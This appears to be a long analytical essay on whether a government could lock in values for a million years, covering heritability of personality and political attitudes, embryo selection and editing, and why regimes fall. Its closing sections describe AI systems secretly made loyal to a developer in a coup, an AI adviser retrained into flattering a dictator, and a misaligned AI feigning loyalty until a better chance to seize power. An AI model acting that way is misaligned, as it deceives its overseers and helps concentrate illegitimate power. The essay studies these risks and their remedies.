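Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. Sharing the other half of that DNA seems to add 0.2 to the correlation, so sharing all of it should add 0.4, which gives a heritability of 40%. A further 20% of the variation would come from other things twins share, such as their home. The remaining 40% would come from experiences they don't share and from measurement error.

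Vukasović and Bratko (2015), in *Heritability of personality*, combined 62 results covering more than 100,000 people and estimated that genes account for 40% of the differences in personality. Twin studies gave a higher figure (47%) than studies of families and adopted children (22%). *Heritability of Cardiovascular and Personality Traits in 6,148 Sardinians*, a family study, found an average of 19% for 35 personality traits, compared with 51% for five body measurements. *Personality Genomics*, a 2025 review by Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, reports that growing up in the same household does not usually make people more alike in personality.

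Political attitudes look about as heritable as personality. *Political Attitude and Fertility* reports that twin studies in various cultures have put the heritability of political attitudes between 30% and 64%. In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) studied American twins and added findings from Australia. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Voting Your Genes*, they used the reactions of nearly 4,500 pairs of twins to 28 short terms, such as "school prayer". They concluded that genes play an important part in people's attitudes but a more modest part in party identification.

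For conservatism, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites estimates of 65% for men and 45% for women from a study of twins and their relatives in Virginia, and 56% from twins who grew up apart. These figures are only roughly comparable, because researchers have used several versions of the same questionnaire. (Hatemi and colleagues had to combine different versions in their 2014 search for genetic variants linked to political views.)

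*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* also describes a study of twins aged 9 to 75, in which genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after about age 20. Before then, differences in conservatism seemed to depend on age and surroundings. One explanation is that adults can choose their friends, jobs and reading, so their inherited dispositions have more effect. If that is right, a government that tested its citizens' loyalty at 18 might overestimate how well its schools had worked.

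Critics of twin studies say that parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would make genes look more important than they are. Alford and colleagues reply that parents often mistake fraternal twins for identical ones, yet these pairs are still less alike than truly identical twins. They add that twins who see each other more often do not hold more similar attitudes. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) later used new data to test whether the environment alone could explain twins' political similarity, and found little support for this. Their team included all three of the original researchers, so the test was not fully independent.

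### What DNA adds

Unlike twin studies, which don't examine anyone's genes, genome-wide association studies check hundreds of thousands or millions of common genetic variants to see which are more frequent in people who score high on a trait. Early studies were too small to be reliable. *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* (2012) studied just over 8,000 people and estimated that common variants accounted for 7.2% of the differences in personality. A few years later, *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits* estimated 15% for neuroticism and 21% for openness, but found nothing significant for the other three traits.

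The largest study so far, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues combined data from 46 groups of participants. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* reports that the data covered over 1.1 million people for neuroticism, and about 600,000 for extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The estimates below come from very different methods, and the DNA figures are from the study's published peer-review file.

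| Method | Differences in personality associated with genes |
|---|---|
| Twin studies | 47% |
| Family and adoption studies | 22% |
| Common variants | 4.8% to 9.3%, depending on the trait |
| Common variants, if every questionnaire were as reliable as a typical one | 9.3% to 13.3% |
| Polygenic scores | about 3% |

Part of the gap between the twin figure and the common-variant figure exists because the DNA studies miss some genetic effects. They mostly miss rare variants, which might have larger effects. They also add up the effects of separate variants, so they miss most effects that depend on a combination. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share far fewer. In their 2025 review, Schwaba and colleagues point out that identical twins are often more than twice as similar in personality as fraternal twins, which adding up separate effects cannot explain. The effects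 of combinations could also help explain why family studies, which compare relatives who share fewer combinations, give lower figures than twin studies.

The rest of the gap may exist because twin studies overestimate the influence of genes. Michel Nivard, who worked on the *Nature* study, told Live Science that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genes. If genes matter more in some homes than in others, twin studies also count that effect as genetic.

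People tend to marry others like themselves, which should make twin estimates of heritability too low. If both parents carry similar variants, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant ones. In the example above, this might raise their correlation from 0.4 to 0.45, which would lower the heritability estimate from 40% to 30%. The effect must be small for personality, since the correlations between mothers and fathers in one large group in the *Nature* study ranged from only 0.07 to 0.18. Partners resemble each other much more in politics and religion, so twin studies might underestimate how heritable those attitudes are.

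Another method suggests that much of the missing genetic influence is real. Full siblings share about half of their DNA on average, but by chance some pairs share 40% and others 60%. Researchers can check whether pairs who share more DNA are also more alike. The peer-review file cites estimates of genetic influence from this method of 34% for well-being, 44% for risk-taking and 48% for whether people prefer talking or listening. These give the twin studies some support, but they were the only such estimates for personality at the time and don't settle the question.

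### How well DNA predicts a person

Anyone who wants to design children needs to know which variants to choose, and the twin figure is the wrong guide for that. The polygenic scores in the *Nature* study had an average correlation of 0.165 with personality, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Squaring this gives the share of the differences that the scores explain, about 2.7%. Even someone whose score for a trait was in the top 2% or so would have only about a 63% chance of being above average in that trait. The study states that the scores cannot predict a particular person's behaviour.

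The scores do seem to reflect the effects of genes. Which variants a child gets from each parent is random, so differences between fraternal twins work like a natural experiment. A score that predicted personality only because families with certain variants also lived in certain places would not predict differences between such twins. In British and Dutch twins, the scores predicted differences within pairs with a strength of 0.158, almost the same as in the population. One reviewer noted that such tests rule out large distortions better than small ones. The scores also predict less well for some ancestries than others, which is a problem for any government with a diverse population. In one American sample, their predictive strength averaged 0.174 for people of European ancestry but only about 0.05 for people of African ancestry, who made up about 5% of the people in the original data.

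### From a gene to a value

Genetic variants can influence people's opinions indirectly, but they don't encode a view on a particular issue such as school prayer. A variant can slightly change how the brain develops or works, which may make someone a little more anxious or curious. That trait then affects which ideas appeal to the person, while the surrounding culture determines which ideas are available. For example, Schwaba and colleagues report in a review that people with a genetic tendency towards openness were more likely to live in cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by midlife. They would probably meet more kinds of people there, and might change their views as a result.

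When genes influence opinions through personality, their effect gets weaker at each step. Suppose a polygenic score has a correlation of 0.165 with openness, and openness has a correlation of 0.3 with support for open borders. If the score affects that opinion only through openness, its correlation with the opinion will be about 0.05, and it will explain about 0.25% of the variation in that opinion. Genes may also affect attitudes by other routes, which could be why twin studies find that attitudes are as heritable as personality.

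Culture can even change what counts as a trait. The review gives a hypothetical example of genetic variants that make people sarcastic in both Britain and the United States. If Americans considered sarcasm more disagreeable than the British did, the same variants would appear to lower agreeableness more in the United States than in Britain. In actual data, the genetic associations with agreeableness do vary more between groups of people than those with the other four traits.

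Alford, Funk and Hibbing's result about parties fits this account. A party is a product of one country's history and can reverse its policies while keeping its name. A general preference for order or novelty could influence people's attitudes in any century, but it would not lead them to the same party each time.

### When opinions change and genes don't

Attitudes to same-sex marriage have changed unusually fast. Most Americans opposed it in the 1990s, but by the late 2010s most supported it. Part of the change came from younger people replacing older ones, but many adults also changed their minds without any change in their genes.

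Natural selection could not plausibly explain a large change in values within a generation. For example, if support for a reform doubled from 30% to 60% in one generation, and people's willingness to support it followed a bell curve with a heritability of 40%, average willingness would have to rise by about 0.78 standard deviations. Breeders predict the change in one generation by multiplying heritability by how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's. The parents would therefore have to average about 1.9 standard deviations above the population, which is roughly what would happen if only the most supportive 7% of people had children.

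Twin studies could still be right despite this change. As with the loyalty scores, everyone's views could have shifted while their ranking stayed much the same, so that the people who were most hesitant in 1995 were still the most hesitant 20 years later. The same disposition can also produce opposite opinions at different times. A conformist might have opposed same-sex marriage when her neighbours did and supported it once they changed their minds. Someone uneasy about anything unfamiliar might have relaxed after going to a cousin's same-sex wedding.

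This change shows that an attitude can be substantially heritable and still reverse within a working lifetime. To lock in values, a government that fixed its citizens' genes would therefore still have to control what they heard and whom they met. However, one fast change is not enough to establish how often attitudes move, and some may be much harder to shift.

### Dispositions that designers might shift

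If designers found enough of the right variants, they could plausibly change how common some dispositions were. The evidence varies:

- **Aggression.** The nearest evidence concerns externalising behaviour, a broad group of problems with self-control. Schwaba and colleagues' review reports that people with higher polygenic scores for it were more likely to have been arrested, used illegal drugs or lost a job. However, family circumstances distort these scores more than they distort scores for the five main personality traits.
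- **Empathy.** Compassion is part of agreeableness, for which prediction is weaker than for the other four traits. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, found that political personality shares some of its genetic influences with trust and altruism, so a change in one might affect the others.
- **Conformity.** *Replication and characterization of CADM2 and MSRA genes on human behavior* examined 16 traits, including compliance, in up to 140,487 people, and found that common variants accounted for between 5% and 19% of the differences. Right-wing authoritarianism, which includes deference to authority, is also partly genetic according to the earlier research that Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025) summarise in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*.

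Changing one disposition would probably change others too. Of the 579 main genetic variants associated with externalising behaviour, 93% were in parts of the genome that researchers had already linked to other traits.

Stubbornness might preserve a doctrine better than any of these, because stubborn citizens would be slower than conformists to follow leaders who abandoned it. Alford and colleagues suggest that genes may affect how flexible people's attitudes are more than which attitudes they hold. For example, genes might influence whether someone thinks abortion is always wrong or thinks it depends on the circumstances. The idea is speculative, though. Alford and colleagues illustrated it with a study in which one variant of a serotonin gene seemed to make people more vulnerable to depression after stressful events, and most early findings of this kind about individual genes have since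 failed to replicate.

None of these dispositions is a belief in a particular doctrine. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can store roughly 750 megabytes, more than enough for the full text of the million-year government's doctrine. But a child born with that text in her DNA would know nothing about it, because cells use genes to make proteins and cannot turn a written sentence into a belief.

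Some animals inherit specific behaviour. Spiders can spin webs without being taught, so we can't rule out that a genome could produce something like a rule. But web-spinning evolved over millions of years of catching insects, and nobody knows how to design an instinct that complex, let alone one about property law. With present knowledge, a government that banned owning land could at most make a child slightly more likely to accept the ban, and it would still have to teach her what owning land means.

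## Could selection or editing make a population's traits permanent?

To make a population permanently conformist, a government would have to greatly increase conformity in nearly everyone and then keep it from falling again. Parents can already choose between embryos for some traits, and researchers have edited human embryos in the laboratory, but neither technique can yet change a personality trait by much.

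### What companies and clinics can do in 2026

The American company Nucleus Genomics sells polygenic scores for IVF embryos. In September 2026 it expanded its catalogue to 35 prediction models, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). These cover diseases such as breast cancer and schizophrenia, as well as height, eye colour, baldness and IQ. Nucleus says it can also screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

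A competitor, Herasight, recently started selling a $25,000 test that estimates the risk of autism and schizophrenia by counting rare damaging mutations. Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“* describes how one of the company's geneticists used it. He and his wife had only two viable embryos, which scored 88 and about 60 on a risk scale from 0 to 100, and they chose the one with the lower score. Press coverage of these companies mentions no test for conformity, obedience or any other personality trait.

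Nucleus advertises a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that choosing the top embryo instead of an average one gains half of that, about 7 points. With five embryos, the gain is about 5 points. In September, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would turn out smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

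The objection seems fair even on the company's own figures. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the differences in cognitive ability between siblings. At that accuracy, the top-scoring embryo of five would be the most intelligent a little over a third of the time, compared with a fifth of the time for one chosen at random.

Nucleus and Herasight each tested their own polygenic scores for intelligence by comparing siblings. This is the right kind of test because scores for cognitive traits also pick up differences between families that *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* does not find between siblings. In *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, Herasight's score kept about 88% of its strength in comparisons between siblings.

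An earlier outside estimate was much lower. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimated that the best score then available explained 4.9% of the differences in IQ within families, and that no such score could explain more than 14%. Nucleus's 19% exceeds that limit, perhaps because the company adjusted its figure for the unreliability of the IQ test. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic embryo screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it yet.

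Editing is further from the clinic than selection. The Columbia University researchers who edited embryos with little chromosome damage have published their results only as a preprint, before peer review. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos, twin girls whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. According to D'Agostino, the edits did not produce the intended mutation, but the girls can pass them on to their children.

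Another technology, in vitro gametogenesis, would turn ordinary body cells into eggs or sperm. It has worked in mice, but clinics do not offer it. With it, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of a handful, which is why Herasight's co-founder calls it a priority in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

The law is generally stricter on editing than on selection. American clinics may offer polygenic screening, but a clause in Congress's annual spending bills stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical trial of heritable editing. The Hastings Center's *Polygenic Embryo Screening* explains that the UK's fertility regulator licenses embryo tests only for certain purposes, such as avoiding serious genetic disease. According to an opinion piece in Live Science (2026), the UK, Germany and France have banned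 polygenic selection, though loopholes remain.

A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, although no Chinese law then dealt directly with embryo editing. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime. The United Arab Emirates restricts changes to human traits in embryos but allows genetic research on disease, and an American startup called Preventive has explored working there. The NESS's *Are Genetically Engineered Humans Coming* (2026) reports that more than 70 countries have rules on heritable editing, but that there is no binding international law. These rules could restrain families like Sally's, but a government that wanted to redesign its citizens could change its laws.

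### How much choosing an embryo can shift a trait

A short formula gives the expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring of *n* embryos instead of a random one:

gain = i(*n*) × R × σ / √2

Here i(*n*) is the expected distance above average, in standard deviations, of the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. R is the correlation between the score and the trait, so R² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains, and σ is the trait's standard deviation. The formula divides by √2 because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population.

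If a score explains 5% of the differences in a trait, R is 0.224, and choosing among five embryos gives a gain of 1.16 × 0.224 / 1.41, or about 0.18 standard deviations. For IQ that would be 2.8 points, close to the 2.5 that a study in *Cell* estimated in 2019. If the score explains 19%, as Nucleus says its score does, the formula gives 5.4 points for five embryos and 7.1 for ten, which matches the company's claims. Nucleus's arithmetic therefore seems correct, and the dispute is about whether its score is as accurate as the company says.

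Scores for personality are much weaker. The best current within-family correlation is 0.158, in British and Dutch twins. At that level, choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos would raise the trait by 0.13 standard deviations on average. If the parents were average, their child's chance of being above average in the trait would rise from 50% to about 55%.

The gain also depends on the trait. In *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, an earlier version of the *Nature* study on personality, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that scores predicted extraversion best and agreeableness worst. Selecting among five embryos would give a gain of about 0.16 standard deviations for extraversion and 0.08 for agreeableness.

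More embryos would help only a little, because i(*n*) grows very slowly. With 1,000 embryos and today's scores, the gain for an average personality trait would still be only 0.36 standard deviations. Better scores would also help, but their benefit is limited too. Schwaba and colleagues estimated from comparisons of relatives that common variants explain between 7.6% and 13.4% of the differences in personality, depending on the trait. A perfect score built from these variants, used to choose among 1,000 embryos, would shift a trait by about 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations.

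Editing has no such limit in principle, but it would take a great many edits. The typical variant that Schwaba and colleagues linked to extraversion changes it by about 0.009 standard deviations per copy. Raising a trait by two standard deviations with variants of that size would require changing about 220 copies in each embryo. It would also require knowing which variants cause the effect, and many of the known ones are only markers near the causal ones.

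### How many people would still disobey

Suppose designers overcame all of this. In the online discussion about Sally, the defender of germline engineering imagined an "Obedience Quotient" that works like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If designers raised the average to 130 without changing the spread, the typical citizen would be more obedient than about 98% of people used to be. About 2.3% of children would still score below the old average, and 0.13% would score below 85.

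The government could go further and remove every genetic difference that affects obedience. Citizens would then be as similar in obedience as identical twins, who still differ from each other. If heritability were 40%, the other 60% of the variance would remain, and the standard deviation would fall only from 15 to 11.6. About 0.5% of people would score below 100, and 0.005% below 85. The table gives the numbers for a country of ten million.

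| What the designers achieve | People below 100 | People below 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 million | 1.6 million |
| Every child is the best of five embryos, by today's personality scores | 4.5 million | 1.3 million |
| The average rises to 130 | 228,000 | 13,500 |
| The average rises to 130 and all genetic differences disappear | 49,000 | 540 |

A few hundred or a few thousand very disobedient people could matter a great deal if they found each other, but a government that also ran the schools and police might keep them apart. It could also use its control over upbringing to make people more alike. If it halved the remaining variance in the last row, only about 1,300 people would be below 100, and probably nobody would be below 85.

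These figures rely on the bell curve at its extremes, where it is least reliable. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a brain injury, or an experience such as seeing police kill a friend, that makes them disobedient whatever their genes. That would add 10,000 dissenters, far more than the 540 in the last row. The calculation also treats people's experiences as independent, but a lost war or a famine could make millions of people less obedient in the same month. A person with average obedience might also never rebel, and a very obedient one might obey a rebel leader.

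### Partial uptake and marriage

A government that used only embryo selection would change its population slowly. If every couple in the country used IVF and chose the embryo with the highest genetic score for obedience out of five, with scores as good as today's, average obedience would take about 15 generations, or nearly 400 years, to rise by two standard deviations. If only 10% of couples did so, it would take about 150 generations.

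The score would also have to keep predicting the same trait for all that time. If cultural change altered the variants' effects, as in the example of sarcasm, parents could end up selecting for a different trait.

Some evidence suggests that gains might partly reverse in later generations. The Infinitesimal describes several studies in which variants seemed to affect carriers one way and their children the opposite way, through upbringing or the family's circumstances. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two effects was −0.42. According to The Infinitesimal, however, some unidentified distortion in the data is a more likely explanation. Schwaba and colleagues found little sign of this problem for personality, since about 96% of what their scores predicted came from genes that parents had passed on directly.

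Intermarriage would dilute the trait much faster. Suppose an edited 1% of the population is two standard deviations above average in conformity, and its members choose partners at random. If the effects of the variants add up, their children will be about one standard deviation above average, their grandchildren half of one, and the fifth generation only about 0.06. If nothing selected against the variants, they could persist for a very long time, but they would make the whole population only about 0.02 standard deviations more conformist than before, which is too little to notice.

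This dilution is roughly why Henrich doubts that embryo selection by the wealthy would have lasting effects. His argument is a good one against a lasting gap between groups, but weaker against a lasting change in the population's average. That change could be large if most people selected for the same trait.

Strict sorting by marriage can separate groups in one generation. In *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science*, Weight and Harpending (2016) imagine that people of above-average height start marrying only each other, as do people of below-average height. With a heritability of 80%, the children of the two groups would differ on average by 1.28 standard deviations, or almost 10 centimetres. For a personality trait with a heritability of 40%, the same rule would produce a gap of 0.64 standard deviations.

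Real couples fall far short of this. Schwaba and colleagues estimate the genetic correlation between spouses at only 0.01 to 0.04 for the five main personality traits, compared with 0.37 for education. People who paid to select for intelligence might therefore tend to marry each other because they met at university. But people who selected for conformity would probably need a barrier such as religion to keep them from marrying outsiders.

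### A community that selects itself

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, have such a barrier. Hardly anyone joins them from outside, but some of their young people leave. If those who leave have the personalities least suited to Amish life, the group could become genetically more suited to it without any technology. Weight and Harpending estimated how fast this could happen with the breeder's equation, which multiplies a trait's heritability by how far the parents differ from the population average.

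If the least suited 10% of a group leave in each generation, the average trait score of those who stay rises by 0.2 standard deviations. With a heritability of 50%, their children keep half of this gain, so the group moves by 0.1 standard deviations per generation. That is only slightly less than couples could achieve by using today's genetic scores for personality to choose the best of five embryos. Over ten generations, about as long as the Amish have been in America, the change would add up to one standard deviation.

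Weight and Harpending compared this with the answers that 25 Amish men and 25 non-Amish neighbours in Indiana gave to a personality questionnaire for a study published in 1970. The Amish men described themselves as more conscientious, traditional and humble. On a scale that combined all the answers, Weight and Harpending put the gap at 2.8 standard deviations, far too large for their genetic model to account for. They concluded that other social forces, such as what families teach, mostly explained the difference.

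They seem to have made a mistake, because the gap is 2.8 units on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.32 units, or about 2.1 standard deviations. Their model could explain almost half of that gap. It could explain all of it if 20% had left in each generation and heritability were 75%. But the model assumes that personality alone decides who leaves. Someone might leave because she fell in love with an outsider or because her family couldn't afford a farm, and such departures would slow the genetic change.

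The result is therefore a rough upper estimate, based on 50 young men. It suggests that a closed community can change noticeably in a few centuries, and that upbringing probably did at least as much as genes to make the Amish different. Some young people still leave the Amish.

### Shuffling and new mutations

Even if nobody could leave or join the population, children would differ from their parents. Each parent passes on a random half of their genes, so two very obedient parents with different gene variants can have a much less obedient child. With a heritability of 40%, this shuffling alone would make siblings' scores on the obedience scale vary with a standard deviation of about 6.7 points.

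Selection does little to prevent this. Weight and Harpending point out that in breeding experiments, selection usually has only a small effect on how much a population varies. It makes the parents of each generation somewhat more alike, but random mating within the group then restores much of the lost variation. To remove the genetic differences, as in the last row of the table, the government would have to give everybody the same variants. Schwaba and colleagues estimate that about 16,000 common variants affect a typical personality trait, and rare variants would add more.

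After that, only mutation could make people differ genetically again. In experiments on animals and plants, each generation's new mutations typically add about a thousandth as much variance as the environment causes. The obedience scale has a total variance of 225, of which 135 comes from the environment and 90 from genes. Mutations would therefore add about 0.135 per generation and take about 670 generations, or 17,000 years, to replace the lost 90.

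This estimate is very rough, because nobody has measured the rate for obedience, and rates for other traits can be ten times higher or lower. The answer could be anywhere from about 1,700 to 170,000 years. That whole range is much shorter than a million years, but too long to help anyone living in the first few centuries of the government's rule. The government could also edit out new mutations in every generation, much as it reloads its original AI judge.

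The NESS warns that widespread editing could reduce genetic diversity, and that a variant that raises one risk often has some other benefit. A government that gave everyone the same variants might leave them all vulnerable to the same disease.

### Being able to change back

As the defender of germline engineering argued, the same tools could undo much of what they had done. But selection can only choose among variants that the parents still carry. If the government had removed a variant from everybody, restoring it would require editing and a record of the variant. Databases such as UK Biobank, which already holds genetic data on about half a million people, would make such records hard to lose by accident, though a government could destroy its own copies.

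People who already exist are harder to change. Nobody can return He Jiankui's twins to the genomes they would have had. Their descendants could perhaps avoid inheriting his edits, but D'Agostino notes that reversing such an edit would take another intervention and the technology, money and motivation to carry it out.

Motivation would be the main obstacle to reversing the edits in a fully edited country. In a mixed population, a family that wants to keep an unusual trait has to act in every generation, by selecting again or by finding the right partners, or the trait fades. Once everybody carries the edits, they persist without any action. A couple who disliked the policy and refused all treatment would still pass the edited genes to their children.

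Whether people would want to change back depends partly on which trait the government chose. Very obedient citizens would probably accept a reversal if a new leader ordered one, so the trait could disappear within a generation or two of that leader taking power. Citizens edited to feel disgust at anything unfamiliar might refuse even if their leader asked them to reverse it, because unedited children would disgust them too.

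## Could anyone gain and keep enough control?

Even with perfectly loyal machines, the million-year government could fall to a stronger country. Forethought's paper on AGI and lock-in lists what brought down past governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies, and rebellion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that none of these has to threaten a future government. But the causes often overlapped. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies defeated it. An invader is much more dangerous with local allies, so a government can't judge its safety by considering one threat at a time.

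### Foreign rivals

Nazi Germany promised to last 1,000 years but fell after 12 because it lost a war. Hitler was only 56 when he died, and the Germans had not overthrown him, so his regime might have lasted much longer without strong enemies. In extracts from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He writes that if it was by accident, totalitarianism is one of the most important global risks, because future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

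Rivals can also change a country without conquering it. When Japan was fairly isolated under the Tokugawa shoguns, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns. Then an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the government began to rearm. Finnveden and colleagues, who take the example from Jared Diamond, presume that the government feared fighting well-equipped outsiders. Similarly, the million-year government could ban a technology only while no neighbour threatened it with that technology.

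Rival countries can also weaken a totalitarian state by offering better lives. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. In his account, totalitarian states can last only if their leaders' successors believe in the system, but to keep up with rivals they have to let those successors learn about the outside world, which may destroy their belief.

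AI might weaken this dilemma, because machines could study foreign research and copy foreign weapons while the ruler's heirs learned nothing about life abroad. But AI would not protect a country from a stronger neighbour that also had AI. Somebody would have to unite or dominate the world to remove that threat, which is why Caplan considers movement towards world government the great political danger. Finnveden and colleagues point out that world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future, though their point is not a reason to expect one.

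MacAskill gives a reason to expect one country or alliance to pull far ahead. If AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could grow into a decisive one. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. If capabilities double every year, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader will be twice as capable as the follower after 18 months and seven times as capable after 23 months.

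No technology can accelerate like this forever, and once the leader slowed down, the follower could catch up. The leader would have to use its advantage while it lasted. Its rivals might also anticipate this and steal the technology or attack early. The argument makes a dominant power more plausible, but whether one emerges depends on the size of the leader's lead, how quickly it acts, and whether it is willing to act at all.

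### Death and succession

Caplan bases his argument that succession changes a regime's ideology largely on what happened after Stalin and Mao died. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks new leaders loosened control partly because they had heard about richer, freer countries.

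Historians disagree about how these successions worked. Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) introduces Joseph Torigian, whose book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* gives a revisionist account of both. The book's title describes a struggle for power more than a contest between reformers and hardliners. If Torigian is right, the successor with the more appealing ideas will not necessarily win. Caplan's main point would still hold, because a ruler who cannot predict who will win cannot be sure that his ideology will outlive him.

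The death of a dictator usually leaves his regime in place. Most changes of leader create an opportunity to change the regime, but Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that death in office does not. They noted that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old, but warned supporters of democracy not to expect much change from their deaths.

This is compatible with Caplan's account because he is mainly interested in what regimes do. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese Communist Party still rules, but the policies of both changed greatly. That could satisfy a government that cared only about staying in power, but not the million-year government, which wants to preserve a doctrine.

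Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule, which seems to count against Caplan. Sandberg says dictators last about 12 years on average, and relatively few die of natural causes while in power. Most lose power to the ambitious people around them.

But AI might replace the soldiers and officials a dictator depends on. Suppose dictators who didn't age would last 16 years on average, with the same risk of overthrow every year, which would be about 6%. If loyal AI soldiers and officials cut that risk by nine-tenths, the average would rise to 160 years. A dictator who took power at 50 and still aged would die long before then. Ending ageing would therefore add little to dictators' time in power while they are likely to lose it in other ways, but could add a great deal if AI made those other ways unlikely.

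An average can also hide extreme cases. If one dictator in 50 could hold power for 1,000 years if he didn't age, we couldn't tell from historical records, because every dictator in them was mortal. Sandberg's estimate is therefore weak evidence of how long dictators could rule if they lived longer and had automated armies.

### New technology and bad decisions

AI would probably make government less stable before making it more stable. Rapid progress could produce weapons and ideas that no ruler had prepared for. MacAskill mentions highly persuasive new ideologies and bioweapons that many people could obtain. He thinks leaders would respond with measures such as widespread surveillance, which might prevent disasters but would also help those leaders stay in power. Upheavals from new technology would end only when people had little left to invent, or when one group was so dominant that no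 invention could help its opponents enough to end its dominance.

Rulers also destroy themselves through bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* proposes a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. They are less able to warn him about mistakes such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

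An AI adviser could be extremely competent without trying to replace a dictator, so he might no longer have to choose between competence and loyalty. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast far ahead and help leaders avoid losing power by mistake. In the model, however, such mistakes also happen because institutions give informed subordinates no way to stop a decision. Saddam could have ignored excellent advice from an AI as easily as from a general. If he had kept retraining the AI until he liked its advice, it might have learned to flatter him too. And better planning might not have made him any safer if Kuwait's allies had been equally well advised.

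### Rebellion and surveillance

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that the army or police join or decline to stop from those that succeed even though the security forces oppose them throughout. Soldiers have often ended a regime by refusing to fire on a crowd. If machines did the soldiers' work and reliably obeyed the government, rebels would have to defeat them, which would be nearly impossible if the government were much stronger than everyone else.

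*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, used data on government contracts, AI firms and protests to study facial recognition in China. Governments bought more of the technology after local unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Firms that won these contracts also innovated more, including for commercial customers. This suggests AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. But human police still had to act on what the cameras recorded, and we can't tell from fewer local protests over several years whether a regime would survive a lost war or a split among its leaders.

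A dominant institution could go much further and assign an AI guard to watch each person constantly. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, one guard would cost $87,600 a year, and guards for eight billion people about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the historical range they cite, the annual cost would be just under $20 trillion after 20 years. They also expect AGI to make the world much richer.

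They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. If every machine that mattered were loyal, the government could let people say what they liked, because talk alone would not threaten it. It would mainly have to stop them from building weapons capable of worldwide destruction and from escaping into space to found a rival. It could even let citizens vote on some matters while making revolution impossible. But citizens who could not rebel would depend on the government's willingness to keep counting their votes.

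### Seizing power with AI

The cases so far have assumed a government that is already in charge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group might seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI could do their work instead. A head of state might order military AI systems to obey only him. A developer might secretly make such systems loyal to itself before selling them to the army. Or a few people in a company or government might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

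The proposed remedies address each route. Developers could make AI systems follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise, have outsiders inspect the systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several institutions. These measures would protect a democracy. A dictator would also have reasons to adopt the inspections, since the engineers who train his AI systems may become his most dangerous rivals once those systems have replaced his generals.

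A plotter would also have to trust the AI he used. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter objected that anyone who seized power through AI would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power instead, because the plotter could not easily use people to control it. If the AI handed power back to the plotter after a coup, that would be some evidence that it was loyal. But an AI with other plans might do the same if it expected a better opportunity later. This objection matters more if the plotter needs stronger AI.

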